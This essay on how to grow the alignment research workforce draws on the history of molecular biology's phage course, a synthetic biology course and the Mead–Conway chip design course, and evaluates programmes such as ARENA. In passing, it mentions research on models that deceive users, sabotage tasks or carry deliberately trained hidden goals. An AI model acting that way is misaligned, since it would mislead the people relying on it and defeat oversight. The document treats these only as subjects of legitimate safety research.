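# What the history of new scientific fields teaches about growing the alignment research workforce

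## The alignment research workforce and how scientific fields form

Alignment research is technical work on making AI systems pursue the goals their developers and users intend, and on detecting when they do not. Some researchers design training methods. In a common one, people compare a model's answers, and training then adjusts the model towards the answers they preferred. Others work on interpretability, trying to identify which computations inside a neural network produce a given output. Still others test whether a model will deceive its users or sabotage a task when it has the chance, or design safeguards that should hold even if it does.

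A scientific field forms when scattered people working on a question become a recognised specialty with its own methods, meetings, training and jobs. A summer laboratory course helped to start molecular biology, and short courses and small groups contributed to modern chip design and behavioural economics. Many newcomers to alignment train in a similar way, outside ordinary degrees, through short courses (lasting from a few days to one university term) and fellowships of a few months. Enough time has passed in the older fields to see which newcomers became researchers and which merely took an interest, but no alignment programme is old enough to show this.

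Researchers disagree about what "alignment" covers. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025), an analysis of 6,442 papers from twelve machine-learning and language-processing conferences, describes two communities that disagree about what alignment means or should mean. One focuses on scheming and existential risk, the other on present harms and social bias. Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, argues that the prevailing definition of AI safety entirely excludes harm to Black people. Headcounts of the field mostly cover the safety side of this dispute, so they usually leave out researchers who study, for example, whether a hiring model discriminates.

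### Who does the work, and how many they are

AI companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have their own safety teams, which can work directly on the companies' strongest models. Nonprofits include METR, which measures what AI systems can do on their own, and Redwood Research, which studies how to control a model when nobody can be sure of its aims. University teams are usually one professor's group, though there are larger centres such as the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley. Governments have also begun to hire, with Britain's AI Security Institute hiring the most.

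In September 2025 Stephen McAleese estimated that about 600 full-time equivalents (FTEs) worked on technical AI safety and another 500 on non-technical work such as policy and advocacy. One FTE is one person's full-time work, or the same amount split among several people. McAleese searched for organisations with Google and an AI research tool, then looked at each one's team page, LinkedIn presence and output. McAleese called each organisation's final number an intuitive guess. After a correction for a duplicate entry, the technical list came to 604 FTEs at 67 active organisations. The AI Security Institute had the largest entry, with 50 FTEs. Anthropic had 40, Google DeepMind 30 and OpenAI 15.

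An exponential curve fitted to the years 2010 to 2025 gave growth of 21% a year in technical FTEs. This rate is less reliable than the total because McAleese assigned each organisation its present headcount for every year since its founding. Google DeepMind, for example, is counted as having 30 safety researchers in 2010. The method makes the estimates for the early years too high (one reader remembered at most 30 people in the whole field in 2015, while the model had about 50) and the growth rate too low.

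Readers also objected to the total. A commenter from the Berkeley centre pointed out that McAleese had counted people at AI safety organisations, not everyone working on AI safety. The count missed academics who work on the subject full time but do not use the label. It also missed most Chinese groups, since the technical list has only one Chinese entry, at Peking University. The commenter estimated that the Berkeley centre had about 18 technical FTEs, while the list gave it 10. McAleese agreed that the figure was only a proxy. Another reader noticed that McAleese's revisions of past years had all gone upwards, and inferred that the true current figure might be 50 to 100% higher, or 900 to 1,200 technical FTEs. Other errors inflate the total. The technical list includes AI security and forecasting, which are not alignment research, and a member of a Cambridge centre with 25 FTEs on the non-technical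 list thought that perhaps only a quarter of them belonged on it.

Newer counts measure other things. In March 2026, the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson (2026) made a rough estimate of safety staffing at the leading AI companies in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*. Mentat's summary of the column, *Safety's rounding error*, gives the figure as roughly 373 out of more than 11,000 staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, with about 200 at OpenAI alone. Six months earlier, McAleese had put OpenAI at 15 technical and 10 governance FTEs. This eightfold difference more likely reflects different definitions of who works on safety than half a year of growth, and Mentat complains that Olson's total has no stated definition.

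Papers are easier to count than people. Silva used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025, and found that the share on safety rose from 0.5% to 6.4%. The 2025 share was nearly 1,300 papers, or more than two for every technical FTE on McAleese's list, although those organisations publish much of their work in reports, workshops and blog posts instead. Silva's definition of safety is wide and includes misuse as well as misalignment, but even so, people outside the safety organisations must have written many of these papers. In 2026, only 150 of 954 safety papers from two large machine-learning conferences had a recognisable safety organisation, training programme or funder behind them.

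So the Berkeley objection looks right, and it matters when judging training. A sizeable share of those who now publish on AI safety probably never went through an alignment programme, but did an ordinary machine-learning doctorate and then changed topic.

### The usual route in

Those who do come through the programmes tend to start in a reading group, at a university or online, where a facilitator leads a weekly discussion of set texts. They then take a technical course, in which they write code, train small models and reproduce known results. After that they do a mentored project, and some then get a job. *AI safety fieldbuilding*, a guide from the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, gives examples for each stage: student groups such as Harvard's, BlueDot Impact's online courses, and research fellowships such as MATS and SPAR. Stanford students started MATS, now one of the best-known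 programmes, as a part-time project.

Unlike the teaching that precedes it, the mentored project is an apprenticeship, in which a newcomer does real research under an experienced researcher who gives frequent feedback. Applicants to these fellowships commonly choose from a list of mentors and their projects, so a newcomer's first research topic is often one that somebody else picked. Garg, in *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships*, collected such lists from four programmes (MATS, SPAR, Pivotal and AI Safety Camp) in December 2026, and treats each project as a bet by senior people on which areas the next researchers should train in.

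The route into alignment research has few formal barriers. *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (Larkin, 2026) lists programmes open to people outside the usual academic and company pipelines, and reports that most require neither a doctorate nor previous machine learning publications. Some people also skip stages of the route, and the map includes a paid residency at Anthropic, lasting six weeks to six months, for established technical leaders.

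Training programmes reach many people for a field of this size. According to 80,000 Hours, BlueDot has reached more than 7,000 people since 2021, and nearly 1,000 of them now work full-time in AI safety. Kairos and Constellation, which both run training, estimate that research fellowships will train around 2,000 people in 2026, more than three times McAleese's figure for the technical workforce in 2025.

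If the field had 1,100 FTEs in 2025, as McAleese estimates, and nearly 1,000 people in it had taken a BlueDot course, then BlueDot would have taught about nine in ten of them. That share is too high, partly because the field has grown since September 2025. The rest of the discrepancy must come from BlueDot defining an "AI safety role" more broadly, from McAleese missing some people, or probably from both.

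### Interested people and productive researchers

An interested person has taken the course, follows the debate and perhaps plans to change career. A productive researcher still produces original work, some years after training, that others in the field use. A programme's conversion rate is the share of its participants who become productive researchers. BlueDot's figure of one in seven is not a conversion rate in this sense, because it counts full-time roles, which may be in policy, event management or recruitment. Those jobs may be useful, but counting them does not show whether a course produces researchers.

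Each part of the definition suggests something to measure. Whether people still work in the field is the easiest to find out, since a programme can email its alumni or look them up. But the answer depends on the job market as much as on the person. A capable graduate who finishes in a year without vacancies counts as a loss, and someone who takes a general machine-learning job but keeps writing alignment papers may count as one too. Alumni who have left the field are probably also slower to reply to emails.

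Publications are a more direct measure of research, but they are incomplete, because company researchers keep some results internal and much alignment work never goes to a conference. Assigning credit is a worse problem. A fellow who leaves a three-month programme with a paper has usually written it with the mentor who chose the question, and the author list doesn't show who had the idea and who ran the experiments. The paper is therefore weak evidence about the fellow. Later papers written without that mentor are much better evidence, but they take two or three years to appear.

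Use by other researchers is the most relevant sign of productive research and the hardest to observe. Citations are the obvious proxy, but people cite their friends, and alignment researchers form a close community. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* puts the tendency of safety and ethics researchers to stay within their own group at 83.1%, and finds that contact between the groups depends on a handful of people. A high citation count in such a community could reflect either usefulness or personal ties. A stricter test is whether another group has checked a result and built on it. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) reports a pilot for a planned study of at least 30 alignment papers, which found no independent verification in any of the papers coded. The pilot cannot rule out later replications that were never written up. Still,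 there are currently few replications to use as a sign of productive research.

80,000 Hours cites a survey by Coefficient Giving, the largest funder of AI safety work, of several hundred people already in the field. Over 60% named a specific recruitment, training or support project as one of the most important factors in how they chose their path. This is decent evidence about what drew people in, but it covers only those who stayed and doesn't measure how good they became at the work.

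### What sociologists have found about new specialties

Since the 1960s, historians and sociologists of science have studied how new research areas take hold. Derek de Solla Price drew attention to "invisible colleges", informal circles of scientists who exchange results well before publication. Thomas Kuhn drew attention to paradigms, the shared examples and assumptions that a group of scientists uses to decide what counts as a problem or a solution. Mullins (1972), in *The development of a scientific specialty*, combined the two ideas in an account of how molecular biology grew out of the phage group, a circle of researchers who studied viruses that infect bacteria.

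Mullins tracked four kinds of tie between scientists. *Social Research Glossary* (Harvey, 2012) lists them as serious discussion of current research, co-authorship, a student's apprenticeship to a teacher, and working side by side in the same laboratory. As these ties multiply, a group moves through four stages.

1. In a paradigm group, two or more established scientists have come to see a problem in the same new way. They may never have spoken to each other, and nobody is yet forming groups of students.
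2. In a network, pairs and threes are in regular contact, begin to recruit one another and take on students. The contacts shift a good deal. Without some research success at this point, the development stops.
3. In a cluster, the members know that they are a group, and outsiders often have a name for them. Typically three or more researchers with doctorates, together with graduate students, gather at one or a few institutions and write papers together.
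4. In a specialty, there is a regular process of training and recruitment into jobs that institutions define as belonging to the field. Former students succeed on their own elsewhere, the group disperses, and some of its community spirit goes.

On this account, how much good a course does would depend heavily on the field's stage. A course can do little at the start, because the people who share the new outlook have not settled on problems or methods and have no laboratories for students to join. The gain should be greatest as a network turns into a cluster. Newcomers can then go from the course to working beside people who are solving a known set of problems, and a few extra students noticeably increase what the group can do. Mullins thought students mattered so much because only a few scientists in any field ever have graduate students, and those few do most of the research. Once the specialty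 exists, training becomes routine, and its benefit depends on how many posts there are to fill.

Alignment as a whole doesn't fit neatly into any one stage. It has designated jobs, as a specialty does, but much of its training still runs through fellowships concentrated in a few places, which looks more like a cluster. Its branches also differ in size. By McAleese's list, organisations that mainly do interpretability had about 120 FTEs in 2025. Agent foundations, the mathematical study of idealised reasoning agents, had eight FTEs at three small organisations. The older and larger Machine Intelligence Research Institute was no longer on the list of active groups. If Mullins is right, equally good courses in interpretability and agent foundations should have quite different results, because graduates of the agent foundations course have almost nowhere to continue that work.

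Harvey objects that Mullins based his stage model on one main case and generalized it from a few unsystematic illustrations. Harvey also says that Mullins took resources such as money and posts as given, without asking how some groups get them. Mullins himself held that most groups have no effect on science, but a model drawn from a group that succeeded cannot show how many others reached the second stage with a good course and went no further.

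Belver Griffith and Mullins, also in 1972, argued more narrowly that small, socially coherent groups can bring about major changes within whole disciplines. If coherence is what makes these groups effective, adding people is not enough, and adding them quickly may do harm. Training would help to the extent that it brings newcomers into daily contact with a working group. A course whose graduates scatter to forty cities should produce more people who read the research than people who work on it together. Mullins wrote that a group's needs include a research programme, a centre where students train and someone to do the organising, a role he distinguished from intellectual leadership.

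Scott Frickel and Neil Gross approached the subject from the study of political protest. In *A general theory of scientific/intellectual movements* (2005), they drew on failed movements as well as successful ones, which Mullins had not done systematically. They define a movement as a collective effort to pursue a research programme against resistance from other scientists, and they offer four propositions about when one does well, which Muehlhauser (2014) quotes in *Scott Frickel on intellectual movements*, an interview with Frickel. A movement is more likely to emerge when high-status people have complaints about the prevailing direction of their field. It is more likely to succeed when it has access to key resources such as funding, jobs, prestige and rare equipment, and when its members have places for sustained contact with possible recruits. Its success also depends on members presenting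 their ideas in terms that matter to people already in the discipline.

Alignment does reasonably well by these standards. Geoffrey Hinton, whose work underlies modern neural networks, has said publicly that digital intelligence surpassing humans is a more serious threat than bias and discrimination. Silva quotes this remark with disapproval. Funders pay for the work, and some of the jobs give access to models that no university could train. Training bears on the theory's condition about sites of contact. Frickel and Gross had in mind laboratories, conferences, research retreats and university departments. A residential fellowship would plainly qualify, but a self-paced online course in which nobody meets a working researcher would not.

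This theory offers limited guidance for planning a training programme. Understanding Society's *Mechanisms and intellectual movements* (2014) points out that Frickel and Gross mostly list conditions that favour success and say little about how those conditions work. When Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, asked Frickel who might apply this research, Frickel replied that it was still in development as a recipe for changing science. He added that case studies alone reveal little about the wider forces that make movements rise or fail.

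The larger difficulty is that Frickel and Gross define success differently from Mullins. For Frickel and Gross, a movement succeeds when it gains adherents, prestige and a stable place in institutions, even if its recruits don't learn to do good research. Mullins's model is stricter, since students must become successful in their own right before a cluster becomes a specialty. The two accounts therefore predict different results for a well-run course in a field that has plenty of enthusiasm, money and meeting places but no working group ready to take on the course's graduates. Frickel and Gross's account suggests that the movement would grow, while Mullins's suggests that the course would produce many alumni but very few researchers.

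## Laboratory courses built on a shared experimental system

Mullins based his account of how specialties form on the phage group, which had laboratories that could take on graduates of its summer course. The phage group also had a shared experimental system, meaning a common set of organisms, tools, models or tasks that makes different groups' results comparable. A biographer later counted how many of the early students became known in the field, so the course is a good case for studying what turns newcomers into researchers.

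### Max Delbrück's phage course

About half an hour after a single phage, a virus that infects bacteria, enters a bacterium, the cell bursts and releases a hundred or more new phages. Max Delbrück, a German theoretical physicist who had studied with Niels Bohr, thought that this might be a way to study reproduction at its simplest. According to *Max Ludwig Henning Delbrück* (Hayes, 1993), he went to the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) in 1937 to learn fruit fly genetics, but couldn't master the specialists' jargon in a reasonable time. After missing a seminar on phage by Emory Ellis, he went to ask about it, and Ellis showed him experiments that needed only simple techniques and rudimentary materials. Delbrück therefore knew from his own experience as a newcomer how much the choice of organism affects how soon someone can start.

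From 1940 Delbrück taught physics at Vanderbilt University in Nashville, where he had no biology students. According to the National Academy of Sciences' *Vanderbilt University and the Phage Group* (1993), a chapter of Hayes's memoir, the group began as three people in three cities: Delbrück, Salvador Luria in New York and Alfred Hershey in St Louis. In 1943 Luria and Delbrück used phage to settle a dispute about heredity in bacteria. Some bacteria survive an attack by phage and have resistant descendants, and the dispute was over whether contact with the phage made those few cells resistant or chance mutations had done so beforehand. Luria proposed growing many separate cultures, each from a few cells, then exposing them all to phage and counting the survivors. If contact causes resistance, the counts should vary only through random sampling, with a variance about equal to the mean. If mutation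 causes it, the counts should vary far more, because a culture in which a mutation happened early will contain many resistant descendants. The counts varied far more, which showed that mutation was the cause. Apart from bacteria and phage, the experiment mostly required some probability theory, which Delbrück sent to Luria within two weeks.

Other people's phage results were hard to combine with these, because until 1944 most researchers used viruses and bacteria they had isolated themselves. Delbrück therefore negotiated what the National Academy of Sciences' *Cold Spring Harbor and the Phage and Phycomyces Courses* (1993), another chapter of the memoir, calls a "phage treaty". The parties agreed to concentrate on seven phages, T1 to T7, which all infect strain B of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli*. Researchers had by then used phage to answer one important question, so there was some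 reason to think the system worth agreeing on.

The first course followed in 1945 at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory on Long Island, and Delbrück was the main instructor for three years. The laboratory's director, Milislav Demerec, had himself switched from studying fruit flies to bacteria and phage. Delbrück wanted physicists and biochemists as well as biologists, and the students ranged from young postdoctoral researchers to Leo Szilard, an eminent physicist who came in 1947. Applicants to the first course had to pass a test on elementary calculus, exponential functions, and multiplying and dividing large numbers.

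### Why a beginner's result could count

Suppose a student on the course wanted to know how many new T2 particles each infected bacterium produces. The student dilutes a sample of phage, mixes it with bacteria and spreads the mixture on a plate. The bacteria grow into a cloudy layer, but each phage particle destroys the cells around it and leaves a visible clear spot, or plaque. If a sample diluted ten million times gives 80 plaques, the original held 800 million particles. The student then infects some bacteria, waits for them to burst and counts the phage again. If 50 infected cells have released 6,000 particles, the yield is 120 per cell. The entry test covered this kind of arithmetic because dilution is division by a large number, and bacteria and phage multiply exponentially.

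Before the treaty, a yield of 120 would have described only that student's virus growing in that student's bacteria. Someone in another city who got 40 would have had no reason to think either figure wrong. With T2 and strain B, the student could compare the result with figures from Nashville or New York. A large difference usually meant a mistake, which an instructor could help find. If the difference persisted through several repeats, it was a new finding about T2. Everyone who worked on T2 then had reason to take it seriously and could use the figure in their next experiment. The student could do all this without knowing much biology or thinking up an original question. Since the phage's cycle takes half an hour, there was time to repeat the work before the summer ended.

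Beginners can still contribute in this way. *Characterization of five environmental phages infecting Escherichia coli K-12* describes five phages from a recent training course, three of them new species. The course used a standard laboratory strain, so other groups can use the phages to study how bacteria defend themselves.

Delbrück's later career offers something close to a control for the phage course. In the early 1950s he left phage for *Phycomyces*, a fungus that grows towards light, hoping that it would reveal how living things sense their surroundings. He again led workshops at Cold Spring Harbor. The National Academies Press' *Max Ludwig Henning Delbrück* records eight over twelve years, each lasting about two months, with more than 100 participants in all. Yet the *Phycomyces* group grew slowly, and nobody except Delbrück moved to it from phage, according to the National Academy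 of Sciences' *The Phycomyces Period (1953-81)* (1993). One obstacle was that a genetic cross in the fungus took several months to produce offspring. Chisholm's *Deep Reads* (2014) concludes that Delbrück spent 25 years on *Phycomyces* "to little avail".

The comparison is imperfect because the workshops also took on a different problem. Specialists in the senses wanted electrical recordings, which the fungus couldn't provide. Hayes also judges the results more favorably than Chisholm does. Still, if Delbrück's personality had been the main reason the phage course succeeded, the *Phycomyces* workshops should have done better.

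### What became of the students

Cold Spring Harbor ran the phage course for 26 consecutive years and taught well over 400 people. Hayes reports that at least 30 (about 23%) of the 130 or so people who attended the first ten courses became recognised phage workers or bacterial geneticists. Being recognised is fairly close to being a productive researcher. Hayes gives no similar figure for the 270 or more people who came later, so the rate for all 26 years could be higher or lower.

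The course also may not have been what made those 30 people researchers. Some were established scientists when they arrived, and anyone who passed a mathematics test to spend part of a summer on viruses was probably already inclined to study them. Hayes infers only that the course must at least have confirmed an interest these students already had.

Students who wanted to continue could join Delbrück's laboratory or attend his phage meetings. He moved to Caltech in 1947, and his laboratory there drew recruits about equally from physics and biology. He began the meetings the same year, and the first attracted eight people to Nashville. The fourth took place at Cold Spring Harbor in 1950, and the meetings continued there every year until at least 1981, with hundreds of participants. Cold Spring Harbor's annual symposium was larger still, and 272 scientists attended the 1953 symposium on viruses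 (Cobb, 2013).

These gatherings took the place of a professional society for molecular biologists. The Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory (1969) annual report explained that the biologists had not set one up because the symposium had in effect been their professional meeting for many years. They went there to see friends and hear unpublished results. Anyone who missed it could come to the phage meeting instead, or give a lecture to the phage course. Newcomers on the course would therefore have met visiting established researchers, and former students could return each summer to learn what others were working on.

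"The phage group wasn't much of a group", Delbrück said, except that its members all communicated with one another. He had copied this openness from Bohr's circle in Copenhagen, where people described what they were doing and thinking without worrying about who would get the credit. The treaty made the openness more useful because the laboratories were now sharing news about the same viruses.

### How much credit the course deserves

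Much of this story comes from Delbrück's friends and admirers. In *William C. Summers, The American Phage Group*, a review of a recent history by a molecular biologist, Arun (2024) notes that the best-known early account of the field is a collection of essays celebrating Delbrück. Arun finds that several later books also read as tributes, including one by Hayes, who is the source of the figure of 30 in 130. The figure may well be right, but Hayes had no reason to look for students who took the course and were never heard of again, and he doesn't explain how he decided who was "recognised".

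Summers gives more space to the group's less famous members and to phage research in other countries. Molecular biology also had founders outside the group, so a good summer course evidently wasn't the only way into the new science. Chisholm describes the field as the joint product of the phage group and of structural biology, the study of the shapes of large molecules. André Lwoff, François Jacob and Jacques Monod built up bacterial genetics at the Pasteur Institute in Paris, and Sydney Brenner and Francis Crick used phage in Cambridge to help work out the genetic code. *Chromosome replication, cell growth, division and shape*, a bacteriologist's memoir, lists the chemists around Arthur Kornberg as another founding group and reports that they and Delbrück's circle hardly exchanged information.

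Much of the money for phage research came from funders concerned with disease. Creager (2010) notes in *The paradox of the phage group* that the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis, a polio charity known for its March of Dimes appeal, and the American Cancer Society supported virus research heavily before the federal government did much for basic biomedical science. The Caltech project that introduced Delbrück to phage was meant to investigate the role of viruses in cancer. After he returned to Caltech, the polio charity paid for his phage work. It also gave James Watson a fellowship in 1952, after he lost an earlier one by deciding to move from Copenhagen to Cambridge. The Rockefeller Foundation had previously paid half of Delbrück's salary at Vanderbilt so that he could spend half his time on biology. Some of the 30 recognised researchers therefore probably owed their careers as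 much to polio funding as to what they learned at Cold Spring Harbor. Without the grants, the same course would surely have had a lower conversion rate.

### The cost of agreeing on seven phages

The T phages almost always kill the bacteria they infect. Many other phages can lie dormant in a bacterium, which passes them on to its descendants, until a cell bursts and releases active virus. A laboratory that worked only with T phages could not observe this process, which biologists call lysogeny.

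Delbrück didn't believe in lysogeny, and neither did most microbiologists in the late 1940s, according to *The Contributions* (Loison, Gayon and Burian, 2017), a history of lysogeny research at the Pasteur Institute. Researchers there had argued about it for 25 years when Lwoff took up the question in 1949. He had enjoyed the 1946 symposium at Cold Spring Harbor, but he never took the phage course, and he disliked statistics and preferred to watch individual cells through a microscope. His preference turned out to be an advantage, because counts of phage in a whole culture could not show whether every bacterium was slowly leaking virus or a few were bursting and releasing a lot at once.

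Lwoff and his assistant Antoinette Gutmann used a species of bacterium with unusually large cells. They put a single cell in a tiny drop of fluid, waited for it to divide, moved one daughter to a new drop and repeated this for 19 generations, checking that there was no free phage in the fluid. The descendants could still produce phage. The first cell could not have carried enough particles on its surface to share out at each division. It would have needed at least 2¹⁹, or 524,288, for each cell in the nineteenth generation to have one, which is more than any bacterium could carry. The cells therefore had to be inheriting the virus in some dormant form. Lwoff's group later found that ultraviolet light could trigger its release. The matter was settled by 1953, and the work helped to produce the modern definition of a virus.

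The treaty cannot fully explain the delay, because many microbiologists who had never agreed to it also rejected lysogeny. In *Lysogeny at Mid-Twentieth Century*, a personal account of the period, Bertani (2004) argues that restricting materials, techniques and terms helps laboratories and generations of scientists work together, but that taking this too far stifles new areas and delays some discoveries. Summers is harsher and, according to Arun's summary, says the group left lysogeny out because it interfered with their plans for molecular biology.

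The damage was also limited. By 1951 Delbrück himself had published an article on what he called a "carried phage" (listed in the bibliography of the National Academies Press edition). Élie Wollman of the Pasteur Institute went to work at Caltech, and many of the American group spent time in Paris. The phage group was wrong about lysogeny for a few years, then caught up because others had kept working on different organisms with different methods. If every laboratory had adopted phages T1 to T7, the mistake could have lasted much longer.

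### A later course in a less settled field

Cold Spring Harbor still teaches summer courses. Johnston's *Celebrating 60 Years of the Cold Spring Harbor Phage Course* describes how a course on advanced bacterial genetics replaced the phage course in the 1970s, after new methods for copying and moving genes had changed the field. Maloy (2024), in *Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory Courses in Phage and Bacterial Genetics*, credits this series of courses with spreading new experimental methods to laboratories around the world, and adds that printed manuals spread them further than teaching alone could.

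In 2013 the laboratory added a two-week course in synthetic biology, the design of DNA to make cells do new things. Its founders could not copy the phage course directly, because their field had no established set of techniques. *Ten Years of the Synthetic Biology Summer Course at Cold Spring Harbor* (Haynes, Andrews and colleagues, 2024) describes the format they used instead. In the first week, 16 students learn basic methods in one-day classes, which the instructors can replace as the field changes. In the second week, the students work in small groups on two three-day projects taken from current research in the instructors' laboratories.

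The course does have some shared materials. One is a mixture of the machinery that cells use to read DNA, which works in a test tube and gives results in hours instead of days. Like phage, it lets beginners try something, fail and try again within the course. Students also compete to produce the brightest bacteria they can in three or four days. Everyone gets the same loop of DNA, which makes bacteria glow green, and up to five short pieces of DNA of their own design. They can approach the task however they like, but they can all compare their results by brightness.

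Some of this work has led to publications. In 2013 students helped make the first measurements of how fast certain RNA-only gene circuits respond. A topic from the 2015 course led one student to a new technology for diagnostic tests, and an idea from the 2017 course became a paper two years later. But the instructors had supplied the research questions and much of the equipment, so these papers are better evidence that beginners can help with real research than that they could have done it alone.

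By 2024 the course had 143 alumni from nine summers. Sixteen (11%) had moved up to faculty posts, and 43 (30%) had taken industrial jobs in research, consulting or sales. Neither figure measures how many alumni became researchers, because the industrial jobs include sales and some professors publish very little. Haynes and colleagues, who taught the course, collected the data from LinkedIn and university websites. They say they usually pick applicants whose careers are well under way, and 58% of the students were already working on doctorates, so many would have become researchers without the course.

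### ARENA

Alignment's nearest equivalent is ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, which runs in a London office shared with other AI safety groups. Participants spend up to five weeks writing code, mostly in pairs. An optional first week reviews neural networks. The next three weeks cover interpretability, reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding it) and evaluations (testing what a model can or will do), with one week for each. Participants spend the last week on a project of their own. During the course they also build a small language model from scratch and reproduce results from well-known papers. Like the phage course, ARENA requires applicants to pass a test, but in programming.

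ARENA's latest course, which ended on 26 June 2026, received 571 applications. Of the 27 people who started, 26 finished. Their average rating of their own ability, out of ten, rose from 3.7 to 7.3 in evaluations and from 3.0 to 6.0 in reinforcement learning. They estimated that learning everything alone would have taken 9.6 weeks on average, about a month longer than the course took. One participant thought the speed mattered less than having the structure and motivation to do it at all.

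The evidence that the course led to jobs is limited to two participants who were still in hiring processes when it ended. On the last day, six of the 26 participants had confirmed full-time positions in AI safety, but all six had received their offers before the course began. Six more were in hiring processes, two of which had come about through the course or its office. Eight were applying for jobs, five planned to apply, and one planned to work in a neighbouring field. The previous course, in early 2026, had 29 participants. Four of them were in hiring processes when it ended, and ARENA attributes one of these to the course.

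A fair comparison needs data from years later, because research careers take time to develop and the phage course would have looked no better in the autumn of 1945. ARENA lists research fellowships, Apollo Research, METR and Britain's AI Security Institute among the places its alumni have gone, but it doesn't say how many went to each. In *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Clay analysed more than 600 profiles of people from nine fellowships and found seven links between ARENA and the MATS fellowship. The true number is probably higher, because ARENA wasn't one of the nine and people often leave shorter courses off their profiles.

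ARENA could find out its own conversion rate fairly easily if someone looked up its past participants in 2030 and read their papers. Its last four courses had 110 participants in total (28 and 27 in the earlier two), compared with 130 on the first ten phage courses. If ARENA did as well as the phage course, about 25 of the 110 would eventually produce work that other alignment researchers use.

### How far alignment should standardise

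In some branches of alignment, beginners can now learn on a shared experimental system, much as the phage students did. OpenAI released the language model GPT-2 in 2019, and its smallest version runs on a laptop. Every copy contains the same numbers, so different groups can study the same object. TransformerLens, a free library that ARENA teaches, lets researchers read and alter what passes between the model's layers. To support research on how training shapes models, the nonprofit EleutherAI released Pythia, a family of models of different sizes trained on the same data in the same order. Evaluators can use Inspect, a library from the AI Security Institute, to write tests that other groups can rerun.

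Participants' reactions to the course suggest that interpretability is further along than evaluations. Nine of the 26 chose the interpretability week as their favourite, and only one chose evaluations. Participants felt that the evaluation exercises gave less immediate feedback on whether they were on the right track, and some wanted to know what separates a strong evaluation from a weak one. Some of this was because the exercises were less polished, but it also seems to reflect the state of the research. A student reproducing a known result in GPT-2 can check the answer the same evening, much as a phage student could count plaques, while a student writing a new test for deception has no accepted answer to check it against.

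There is a good case for more standardisation. Alignment research has few replications so far. Common models and tasks would make results easier to check, and checking is useful work that a newcomer can do. Courses could also teach the models and tasks that their graduates' future colleagues already use. This has started to happen. *Applied Cognitive Oversight Tracker*, an events listing, includes a three-week course in New York in July 2026 based on ARENA's curriculum.

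Alignment's materials, however, go out of date much faster than phages. T2 was as useful in 1955 as in 1945. ARENA warns that leading techniques in AI safety can become obsolete within months, and one participant asked whether the course should cut back on interpretability because companies' priorities were changing. An early version of the course taught training at scale, which is no longer a main topic. The latest version adds material on linear probes (simple tests of what information a model's internal state contains) and on controlling a model that may not be trustworthy. Material that changes every six months makes a poor shared standard. Synthetic biology's approach of keeping the course format and replacing the classes would preserve the teaching but not the comparability that a shared standard provides.

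A more serious worry is that alignment could repeat the mistake about lysogeny. GPT-2 is too weak to plan a deception or sabotage a task over several days, which are among the main things alignment researchers fear from stronger models. Researchers won't see such behaviour in GPT-2 however well they understand it, just as nobody could see a dormant virus in a culture of T phages. They partly get round this with "model organisms", models they deliberately train to have a fault such as a hidden goal. These could become a shared system too, and some ARENA participants asked to study them. But a fault that a researcher puts in may be easier to find than one that arises in ordinary training, so relying on model organisms alone would be unwise.

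Conceptual work may have no experiment to standardise. Someone in agent foundations might spend a year trying to define what it means for a system to have a goal. A programming test is a reasonable way to choose people for a programming course, but it would be a poor way to choose people for this work. If fellowships and funders came to treat ARENA's skills as the normal entrance requirement for alignment, they would turn away some of the people most likely to notice that the field was asking the wrong question.

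Interpretability looks settled enough for researchers to agree on tools and test models, and evaluations are getting close. Alignment as a whole is not settled enough for them to agree on which problems matter, and it doesn't need to be. Most of the benefit to the phage group came from sharing viruses and methods. Its mistake was to dismiss lysogeny, which those viruses couldn't show. Biology recovered quickly because Lwoff ran his own department, at an institute that had kept the question open since the 1920s. Conceptual alignment researchers have much less support, with only a few small organisations of their own. A funder that pays for common tools should therefore also set aside some money for researchers whose work doesn't need them.

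## Courses designed for others to teach

Delbrück was the main instructor of the phage course for its first three years, and ARENA teaches fewer than 30 people at a time in one London office. Such a course can reach many more people only if strangers learn to run it elsewhere. A new chip design course spread this way from about 12 universities in the 1979–80 academic year to more than 80 a year later.

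### The Mead–Conway course

In the mid-1970s, a team of specialists needed several months to a year to design a complex chip, the computer architect Lynn Conway recalls in *The M.I.T. 1978 VLSI System Design Course* (2000). (VLSI, or very-large-scale integration, means putting a great many transistors on one chip.) Each manufacturer had its own rules for the width and spacing of wires, often filling 40 pages. Carver Mead, who taught chip design at Caltech, had noticed that students with no background in transistor physics could still complete ambitious designs. In 1976 he and Conway, who worked at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center (PARC), began looking for a much simpler design method.

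Conway's main contribution to the layout rules was to express every dimension as a multiple of a single length, λ, which depends on the precision of the factory. A metal wire, for example, had to be at least 3λ wide. The same drawing of a 3λ wire would produce a 9-micron wire in a factory where λ was 3 microns, and a 7.5-micron wire in a more precise factory where λ was 2.5 microns. The rules now fitted on two pages. Conway (2012), in *Reminiscences of the VLSI Revolution*, admits that her first version was crude and wasted space on the chip. But students could learn the rules quickly and finish a design without knowing much about the factory that would make it, so teachers had far less specialist knowledge to pass on.

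Mead and Conway tested their textbook on students while they were still writing it, as Conway (1982) recounts in *The MPC Adventures*, the text of a January 1981 lecture. In autumn 1977 Mead used the first three chapters at Caltech, and Carlo Séquin used them at Berkeley. Five chapters were ready by February 1978 for courses at Carnegie Mellon and at Washington University in St Louis. The teachers reported problems over the ARPANET, the military-funded forerunner of the internet, and Mead and Conway corrected the drafts as they went.

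That autumn Conway took a full draft to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), where 32 students enrolled and nine members of staff sat in. She lectured for seven weeks, then the students spent seven weeks designing their own chips. On 6 December she sent 19 designs to PARC, where her colleagues combined them to share the manufacturing cost. A Hewlett-Packard laboratory made the chips, and the students had them back by 18 January. One student's memory chip, which could mirror and rotate images, worked completely. Guy Steele's design, an entire microprocessor for the programming language LISP, failed because of three small wiring errors. Conway also learned that the textbook had left out some topics and constraints that designers needed to know.

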